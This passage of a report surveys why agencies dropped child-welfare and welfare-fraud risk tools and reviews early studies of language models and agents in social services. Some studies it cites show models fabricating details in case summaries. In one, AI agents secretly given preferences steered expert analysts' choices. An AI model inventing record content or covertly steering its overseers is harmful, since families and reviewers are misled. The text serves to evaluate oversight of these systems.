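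A few missed deaths are weak evidence about a model's accuracy, since even a good model will miss many events this rare. Walker needed to know what share of all the deaths and serious injuries had occurred among flagged children, but no such figure appeared in the public dispute. A year earlier, Morisy (2016) had filed a request under the state's freedom of information law, *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, for records on the software, including validation studies.

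Vendor secrecy probably contributed to the tool's end, although nobody gave it as the reason. Without a published test, Walker had no evidence to weigh against the deaths, and the agency had shown staff a number whose meaning it did not understand. The tool was also harder to defend because the state had bought it without competitive bidding, and The Chronicle of Social Change lists the no-bid award among three apparent reasons for the withdrawal. George Sheldon, the previous director, had made the award and resigned that June amid a controversy over contracts for associates. However, agencies in seven other states were using versions of the same product at the time, so private ownership does not always lead agencies to drop a tool.

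In *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018), Walker still calls prediction a good tool and praises Allegheny's openness. To get better data, Illinois planned to change how it linked investigations and considered asking legislators to let it keep records of unproven past allegations. The tool's failure could therefore have led to weaker protections for parents.

The London borough of Hackney's trial is less well documented. Around 2015 the council began testing a Xantura system that combined records from several public services to alert social workers to families who might need early help. It paid roughly £360,000 and refused requests for details on commercial grounds. In 2019 it dropped the system at the pilot stage, saying that it had not seen the expected benefits and that data quality varied. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the problem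 was the model or the council's records.

### Oregon's two explanations

Vendors are harder to blame in Oregon's case, because the state built its own tool and described it in detail. Oregon's Department of Human Services introduced the Safety at Screening Tool in 2018, using Allegheny's method but only child welfare records. The department argued that it needed a tool because existing screening barely separated safe children from endangered ones. It reported that children were removed from their homes within two years after 13 percent of the reports that staff investigated and 8 percent of those they closed without investigating.

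The designers also tried to correct for racial bias, which Allegheny's had not. They found that the model's rates of false positives and false negatives differed between racial and ethnic groups, often by a lot. So they set different cutoffs for each group when they turned probabilities into scores from 1 to 4. Two children from different groups with the same predicted chance of removal, say 30 percent, could get a 3 and a 4. The separate cutoffs brought the error rates closer together on past cases, with little loss of accuracy. But the designers counted an error whenever the score and the recorded outcome disagreed. If courts had removed Black children too readily, the correction would have evened out the error rates while treating those unfair removals as correct outcomes.

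On April 29, 2022, the Associated Press published its investigation of the AFST. On May 19, Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff that they would stop using its own tool at the end of June. Senator Ron Wyden, who had questioned the department after the story, welcomed the decision. The timing suggests that the press coverage caused the decision, but the department denied any connection. A spokesperson told Willamette Week (*Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse*, 2022) that officials had chosen a new screening process in 2021 and that the risk score could not work with it.

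Oregon DHS's *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2024* supports that timing. It says the department had been working on the new process with the nonprofit Evident Change since 2020. The motive is less clear. According to the Associated Press' *Oregon Dropping AI Tool Used in Child Abuse Cases* (2022), the staff email said that dropping the algorithm would reduce disparities in investigations, but the spokesperson would not say which disparities had influenced the decision. Perhaps the department had planned the change for years and the coverage affected only how it announced the decision.

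Oregon's replacement, one of the Structured Decision Making tools, helps screeners decide whether an allegation meets the state's legal definition of abuse and how fast to respond. Unlike the old tool, it does not estimate the chance of a later removal. Staff began using it in August 2022, so the hotline seems to have gone a month or more with neither tool. In its report for 2024, the department still "expected" the new tool to reduce racial disparity and gave no figures on whether it had.

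California stopped earlier. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state spent $195,273 developing a statewide model with Putnam-Hornstein's team, then dropped the idea after examining how such a tool might affect racial equity.

### Stopped before launch in Denmark and Japan

Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 people near Copenhagen, planned to find vulnerable children by adding up points for their families' circumstances. A parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dentist's appointment for 300, according to the Eticas Foundation. Danes mocked the dentist rule. Because the published weights were far easier to understand than a machine-learned score, the plan was also easier to attack.

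The municipality of Gladsaxe presented the model as a way to offer help early. Eticas describes it as a plan to take children into state custody before a crisis, and links it to a national program against "parallel societies" in poor neighborhoods. Gladsaxe did not have permission to use the system but kept working on it in 2018, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). Work stopped in 2019, after data protection authorities refused permission and the press criticized the plan. The municipality gave no further explanation.

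The refusal in Gladsaxe ended one project but did not settle whether Denmark would use such models, and other Danish researchers carried on. From November 2018 to February 2019, two municipalities tested a separate tool, inspired by Allegheny's, on 208 cases, according to the CPH Tech Policy Brief.

Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about ¥1 billion on an AI system to advise staff on whether to take a child into temporary custody, but stopped after the system did badly in a test. The system was trained on around 5,000 past cases and used 91 items to give a score from 0 to 100. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported in March 2025 that senior child protection staff had checked its scores against 100 old cases and found 62 of them badly wrong. One child had described a near-fatal beating, but the score was only 2 or 3, apparently because nobody had recorded an injury. The items covered whether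 a child had an injury but not how serious it was.

The test judged the system against the staff's opinions, so it would not have revealed mistakes that both made. But it was cheap, put no family at risk, and exposed a serious fault before the launch. Illinois, by contrast, discovered its system's impossible probabilities when caseworkers were already receiving them.

### Amsterdam, which did what critics ask for

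Amsterdam's attempt to detect welfare fraud is a test of whether a careful process produces a tool worth keeping. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the city wanted a model, which it called Smart Check, to help it investigate fewer applicants for social assistance and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The designers used 15 characteristics of an application and left out nationality, gender, age and postal code. They chose a model whose workings staff could inspect, sought outside reviews, and consulted a council that includes people on benefits. The council's members objected to the whole idea. The city later gave its data and models to journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, who published the story in June 2025.

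The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than other applicants. The designers gave some cases more weight in the training data until the gap nearly disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications over three months.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with real problems. The city ended the project that November.

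The most likely explanation is the selective labels problem. The designers had balanced the model using data on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, but the pilot scored everyone who applied. A correction that works for the people investigated may not work for all applicants. Chance may also have played a part. If a model wrongly flags 10 percent of people in each of two groups of 800, luck alone would produce a gap of 3 percentage points or more between the groups in about one pilot in 20. A city that wants to detect small biases needs a much longer pilot than three months.

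Oregon had used past cases to report that its own fairness correction worked, the same kind of evidence that misled Amsterdam. Amsterdam's reviews and consultations did not make its model useful. The pilot let the city compare the model's results with its caseworkers' performance while stopping was still easy.

### Why Allegheny kept its tool

Allegheny County's openness is the usual explanation for why it kept its screening tool, and openness did help the county correct itself. In January 2018, Hurley reported that officials had raised the tool's accuracy at predicting bad outcomes from around 78 percent to more than 90 percent, but the version they launched that year had an AUC of about 0.76. The figure above 90 percent probably came from information leaking between siblings' records. Chouldechova's team found the leak because the county had let outside researchers work with its data and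 the tool's designers.

Openness also won the county some goodwill at first. A lawyer for the ACLU of Pennsylvania told Hurley that the county was "putting important checks on the process." Five years later, though, the national ACLU used the county's own data to criticize the tool. Amsterdam still stopped, although it was at least as open as the county.

Stable leadership may be just as important, because a leader who has defended a tool for years has reasons to fix it, while a new one can drop it without admitting a mistake. Tolley had just succeeded a minister who supported the New Zealand model. Walker ended a contract that a disgraced predecessor had signed, and Oregon was about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years when it dropped its tool. In Allegheny, Erin Dalton helped introduce the AFST as a deputy and later ran the department.

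Allegheny's critics also lacked the power to stop its tool. A minister could halt New Zealand's study, and regulators could deny Gladsaxe permission. In Allegheny, the ACLU could only publish its audit, and the Justice Department's interest led to no public finding. The tool's survival is therefore poor evidence of its quality. Studies of its effects are better evidence, and their results are mixed.

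### Function drift

Several of these projects began as offers of help. The New Zealand model was meant to direct services to babies, and Hackney's to prompt early support. Many critics feared function drift, meaning that officials would later use the same lists for surveillance or enforcement.

In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) looks for this pattern in six state and county systems. He codes each system at two or three dates on six features, including how well appeals work, where a human checks the output, and what the agency counts as success. The most important feature is who bears the consequences when the system wrongly flags someone. If Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention model does this, the county helps a person who didn't need it, whereas when Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, did it, the state accused an innocent person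 of fraud and demanded money.

Dedyaev finds drift toward control in three systems: MiDAS, New York's unemployment fraud detection and a Medicaid program in Illinois. He finds none in Los Angeles County or in a Washington program for young people leaving foster care, and he codes the AFST as showing no drift.

He compares the process to a ratchet, which turns easily in only one direction. Officials can put a figure on blocked payments but seldom on averted crises, so each budget decision favors control. New York's labor department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud but could not document the figure for state auditors. Reversing course is slow. MiDAS falsely accused about 40,000 people within a few years, and victims waited until 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement.

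The argument about incentives is plausible, but the evidence for the ratchet is thin. Dedyaev did all the coding alone and chose the cases to illustrate parts of his theory. He also writes that MiDAS emerged from the pandemic, although his timeline starts it in 2013. He describes MiDAS as launched to catch fraud, so it is a weak example of support turning into control.

His coding of the AFST as unmoved also leaves out some changes. According to Hurley, the county planned in 2018 to give screeners less freedom to override the tool. It has since extended the low-risk recommendation to more families and younger children. The tool therefore gained influence over routine decisions, but part of that change spares families an investigation, so it isn't simply a move toward control. An agency needs to track how much it delegates separately from whom the errors hurt.

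Dedyaev's most useful finding for child protection comes from Washington, where legislators passed laws in 2018 and 2022 that tied the program to its supportive purpose. A state that scores newborns to offer home visits could likewise pass a law barring hotline staff and investigators from seeing the scores. Without such a law, agencies could easily use a list of high-risk families for something other than its original purpose.

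### What nobody measured

These cases are few, and they are known partly because they were publicized. By 2022 agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, DC, had considered algorithmic tools and at least 11 states had used them, according to an ACLU count cited by the Associated Press. Counties that quietly let a contract lapse or keep a bad tool leave little public record. If the withdrawals that made the news differ from the others, the lessons drawn from them could be wrong.

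None of the agencies stopped because someone had shown that its tool harmed children. Japan and Amsterdam acted on performance tests. Hackney cited uneven data and a lack of benefits, and Illinois cited the cases its tool had missed. New Zealand stopped its study after a minister objected. Gladsaxe stopped after a legal refusal, and Oregon stopped after choosing a new screening process. No one published a study of what happened to children afterward, so it is unknown whether Oregon's screeners missed more children in danger, spared more families a needless investigation, or did neither once the scores were gone.

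A before-and-after study of Oregon would be hard to interpret, because the state changed its whole screening process within weeks of dropping the score. An agency that wants to learn from dropping a tool could turn it off for a random half of referrals for a year, then compare how many children in each half were later treated in hospital for injuries or removed from home. Colorado's trial used the same design to test introducing a tool.

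## Early studies of language models and agents in public services

Social services have also begun using language models, which learn to read and write from huge amounts of text. Research on them provides much less evidence than Colorado's trial. Most studies test models on old records, interview early users or simulate a task, so they can't show whether children or benefit claimants end up better off.

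Unlike the AFST, a language model can read the caller's account, the case notes and the rules, then write a summary, a recommendation or a decision. Developers can also build it into an agent, which acts through other software, for example by approving a claim.

### Tracking families' progress in Canada

A child welfare agency in a large Canadian city worried that some families stayed involved with it longer than necessary. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with the agency to see whether a language model could track families' progress. They had 52,748 case notes on 720 families who left the agency by June 2025. Most families also had a service plan listing activities, such as learning to control anger. The model summarized each note and then answered, yes or no, whether the summary showed work or progress on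 a given activity.

The researchers tested the model on 6,031 notes from 100 cases. One of them labeled the same notes by hand and asked colleagues at the agency about the hard ones. To compare the two sets of labels, they used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In short cases, the labels matched on 80 percent of notes. Chance alone would have produced about 50 percent, so kappa was 0.60, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

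| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worst on the long cases that the agency most wanted to understand. It mostly erred by reporting work on the plan when there was none, so a manager who relied on it might have thought a stalled case was on track.

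A better model would fix some of these errors. The researchers used the smallest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, because they could run it without sending families' records to an outside company. The model treated almost any mention of support as work toward "enhancing their support system," and missed the meaning of a hospital's acronym. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on both. Other errors arose because the researchers had removed people's names, so the model couldn't tell which parent had done what.

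One plan called for a professional mediator to help separated parents agree on custody, but the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating instead. Agency staff could see arguments for and against counting this as progress. In the longest cases, new troubles such as a parent's arrest often made the plan out of date. A model that tracked progress on such a plan perfectly could still give the agency little information about what the family needed.

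The agency delegated nothing to the model, which labeled only past notes. But its labels can later be reused as data. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a study of how agencies allocate scarce help, used the same labeling method on the same agency's notes.

### Drafting social workers' records in Britain

British councils already use language models every day. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 of them use Magic Notes, the transcription tool that most participants in Nesta's workshops accepted.

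Councils use AI to draft notes but do not delegate decisions to it. In Dumfries and Galloway, in Scotland, a worker must edit each note and copy it into the council's system before it enters the file. But any sentence the worker leaves unchanged becomes part of the official record, including any mistakes they missed.

Stephen Morgan, the council's head of social work, described its experience in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish center for children's care. In a pilot with an adult protection team, the tool saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. Workers also felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. Morgan trained 1,100 staff in the tool but let them choose whether to use it, and about 300 do so regularly. These results come from an enthusiastic manager, and the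 council had not yet repeated its earlier study of how workers spend their time.

Independent research also found benefits, along with errors that could do harm. The Alan Turing Institute studied 91 staff in three English councils in 2024. Practitioners reported better direct work with people, but some summaries contained mistakes and assumptions that took a long time to correct. The Ada Lovelace Institute held 39 interviews in 2025, mostly with social workers who used such tools. One had found a summary that included symptoms of suicidal thinking, though nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. Others had seen the wrong people's names, or remarks about the weather in place of a child's distress at their parents' arguments.

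Those workers caught the errors they described, but how carefully workers checked varied widely. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, said at the webinar that some took two minutes and others went line by line, which used up all the time they had saved. None thought errors remained in their own records, but some had seen likely errors in colleagues' records. Allegheny's screeners were also poor judges of how much the score influenced them, so an agency shouldn't rely on workers' own accounts of how well they check.

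The research lacks a comparison with ordinary notes. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the institute's research, accepts that a responsibly used tool may produce records as good as an overstretched worker's, or better. Councils could test this by recording some visits with the family's consent. One worker would write notes by hand and another would edit an AI draft, and reviewers would then check both against the recording without knowing which was which.

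Omissions and slanted wording are harder to catch than invented facts. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records and made a male and a female version of each. Language models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. Llama 3's summaries showed no such difference, but Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and more often downplayed women's. Words such as "disabled," "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*.

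A social worker who saw only one summary would have had no reason to suspect this. Both models were small and dated from 2024, and the study did not test whether the wording changed anyone's care. Even so, the two models gave opposite results despite their similar size and age, so a council can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another. It is also unclear which models councils use. A child protection agency could run the same test by changing a parent's race or disability in old referrals.

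The public seems to accept AI note-taking tools if a person checks the output. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, showed each of 1,102 carers in England one of three versions of a story about a social care assessment. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement minus the share who disagreed, in percentage points.

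| The process... | Worker typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| Treated the person as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| Respected privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |

Participants who read about a check were told that the worker had made sure the summary was accurate and corrected it where necessary. Real checks range from that to a quick skim, so the survey measures support for a safeguard that some councils may not have. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* reports a survey of 155 social workers in which 24 percent had used generative AI without direction from their employer.

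### Deciding benefit claims when facts are missing

Benefits offices are closer to using AI in the decision itself. Colorado's labor department has piloted tools to help staff judge unemployment claims, and New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects more complete information when someone first applies. Staff decide the claims in both states.

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used Colorado's training materials to test whether language models recognize when a case lacks a fact needed to decide it. Some of the cases were complete and others were not. In one example, a worker lost a job over drug use, and the law set five requirements for deciding the claim. Standard models reached the right answer when the case covered all five, but still gave a yes or no when the researchers withheld one.

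Four leading AI platforms had access to the relevant law and guidance, but on average they correctly held off on deciding in only 15 percent of the incomplete cases. More elaborate instructions made them hold off too often, even when the answer was clear. When the researchers then had the AI list the legal requirements, match each to the facts and name any gaps before deciding, it was right in 89 percent of all cases.

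The improvement came from changing the procedure, and the new procedure resembles the checklists that predictive models were supposed to replace. It could also help claimants, because someone who learns which fact is missing can supply it. But the researchers wrote the cases, so they knew what was missing. Real files contain contradictory accounts, and an adjudicator may not know which facts exist.

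Simulations have found errors when agents also act. *HoosierHelp* (2026) tested seven models that talked with a simulated person in need, searched a directory and recommended services. The best model chose exactly the right services in 67.5 percent of 240 conversations. No model included all of the person's requirements in its search more than 38.75 percent of the time. Leaving out a requirement can send someone to a service that will turn them away. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

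*EnvOS* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on approving insurance claims when the policy changed partway through the task. The model completed the task correctly in 1 of 10 runs, and in 9 of 10 when the software showed the current policy again just before approval. The sample was small, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for all 12 comparisons in the study. Still, an agency could add this reminder cheaply, and it would apply to every claim, including those that no supervisor has time to read.

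### Letting a language model build the risk model

An agency can also delegate the design of its risk model to AI. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts outcomes in child welfare, healthcare and employment, to see whether the code would account for the effects of past decisions. Coston's earlier work found that such effects masked risk in the Allegheny data, where successful help made families in danger look safe.

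Under the study's assumptions, the code can correct for this by training only on referrals that the agency closed, as Coston and colleagues had proposed. When the request gave no hint, none of the child welfare code from the six older models did so. Five newer models, which Zhang and Coston tested in September 2026, did so in 23 percent of responses. When the request explained how past decisions had affected outcomes, the newer models' responses were almost always correct. When it also specified the method, 99 to 100 percent of all responses were correct.

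The newest models therefore seem able to do the work but often don't do it without being asked. In another 57 percent of their child welfare responses without a hint, the written explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. Some of these responses described the result as risk under past screening practices. An analyst who checked only that the code ran, without reading the explanation carefully, would have missed the warning and had a model that could misdirect screeners.

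Analysts may not question an AI agent's choices about how to analyze data. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which researchers secretly gave AI agents random preferences about these choices, and expert analysts followed the agents' preferences in 86 percent of choices. An agency that lets a language model choose the target variable may not realize it has delegated a decision.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between predictions, recommendations, decisions and the execution of decisions. Of the systems described here, only the simulated claims agent executed decisions.

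| System | Stage | What the AI does | What people do before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian progress labels | Research on past cases | Labels case notes | The labels have no effect on cases |
| Magic Notes | Daily use | Drafts records of meetings | A worker edits the draft and copies it into the file |
| Colorado and New Hampshire tools | Pilots | Help judge claims or collect facts | Staff decide the claim |
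| Risk model code | Experiment | Chooses what to predict and writes the code | An analyst runs it and an agency adopts it |
| Referral agent | Simulation | Chooses services to recommend | The person decides whether to go |
| Claims agent | Simulation | Approves claims | Nothing |

### How well the lessons from risk scores apply

Allegheny's screeners could compensate for wrongly low scores because they had heard the allegation, which the model did not use. They would lose much of that advantage over a language model that reads the allegation and the whole file. They would still have what they learned by questioning the caller, unless they read only the model's summary of the call. So Allegheny's results don't show that staff would catch a language model's errors.

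The problems with the data carry over more directly. A model can't learn from case notes what happened in homes that nobody visited, or whether a court was right to remove a child. The notes also contain workers' opinions of parents, which a model may repeat as facts. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* describes the appeal of processing thousands of such accounts quickly and consistently, but a model that read biased notes consistently would repeat the same bias in every case.

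Unlike Allegheny's screen, which gave only a number, a language model can produce a page of reasons for any answer, but those reasons may not describe how it reached the answer. In Zhang and Coston's study, anyone could compare the explanation with the code, but a model's written recommendation to investigate a family comes with no such code. A reviewer can still check whether each stated reason is true. If a summary lists a violent father as living in the home when he moved out last year, a parent can point out the mistake even if nobody knows how much it affected the recommendation. Written reasons are therefore more useful to a family than a score of 17, provided the family gets to see them.

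A summary can influence a decision less noticeably than a score does. Teams in Douglas County disputed scores that contradicted their judgment, but they couldn't have disputed a summary's omission of a fact they never saw. Allegheny also doesn't show its score to investigators, while a summary in the case file can reach the investigator, the judge and the screener who takes the next call. The next model may also take the summary as input, which would create a feedback loop. An agency could measure a summary's influence by randomly giving some teams the full file and others the summary, then comparing their decisions.

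Allegheny's software fault affected one county, but when many agencies share a supplier, they may share its mistakes. Suppose 85 councils each produce 1,000 notes a week with the same tool, and 1 note in 1,000 contains a serious fabrication. Together they would have 85 serious errors a week, but each council would see only about one and might dismiss it as a slip. Sharing a supplier also has advantages, since every council could use the same good test and receive the same correction, but they would need to pool their error reports to benefit. Parker warns that a single highly publicized mistake could instead make the whole sector abandon the technology.

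The volume of decisions affects oversight most. Researchers observed Allegheny supervisors taking about six and a half minutes per decision. At that pace, one person would need about 67 eight-hour days to review 5,000 claims from an agent. An agency that gets 5,000 decisions a day would have to review a sample. If 1 percent of the decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. But if reviewers notice only half the errors in the sample, the chance of catching at least one falls to 78 percent.

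Checking a sample of decisions can show that a system is failing, but it won't find most of the people the system has failed. They would have to come forward themselves, so the right to challenge a decision becomes more important as agents make more decisions. The agency also needs a way to stop the agent and reopen its past decisions when one complaint reveals a general fault.

### Whether human review still helps

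The strongest argument against routine review is that people can make a good system worse. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions alone and then with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. They were right 55 percent of the time alone, when guessing would have given 50 percent, and 71 percent with the model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done better to accept all its answers. If late-2026 models outperform staff by a wider margin, each override will be more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Staff may respond by approving everything, and the agency would then be paying for reviews that have no effect.

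That argument is strongest where a question has a known answer and the reviewer has no information beyond what the model has. The participants apparently knew little that the model didn't. In child protection, a worker can visit the home and learn things the model doesn't know. Some disagreements, like the one over the reluctant mediator, are also about what the agency should value. A more capable model could describe that disagreement well, but someone with public authority would still have to settle it.

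Evidence from workplaces is mixed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where customer service workers could take over from an AI agent. Service became faster on all chats, but its quality fell on those the agent was allowed to handle and rose on those left to people. This suggests that an agency might gain more by freeing staff for hard cases than by having them watch easy ones, although a wrongful accusation of neglect harms a family far more than poor service harms a shopper. A randomized trial with benefits caseworkers, summarized in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), found that a chatbot helped them answer factual questions when it was accurate.

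Most of these studies used models well behind the best of late 2026. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, for example, was published in April 2026 but tested 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 180 short accounts of suicide risk, domestic violence and substance misuse. Failures by such models are weak evidence that current ones would fail. Zhang and Coston's study is more relevant because it included new models and measured the improvement. It also found that the models still often needed someone to tell them how the agency's past decisions had shaped its data.

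The best argument for using more capable models is that they could help families as well as agencies. A model could compare a case summary with the recording it came from, or explain a decision in a parent's first language. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for checking whether food benefit decisions in California follow the written rules. The system uses public records of appeals, which include the agency's reasons, the claimant's objections and the result. The agency's notice is often the only explanation claimants have, so a tool that finds a legal error in it could give them grounds to appeal when they otherwise would not have.

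Child protection has no comparable public collection of challenges to screening decisions, because families can rarely challenge those decisions. A parent could ask a very capable model to look for mistakes in the family's file, but only if the agency handed over the file.
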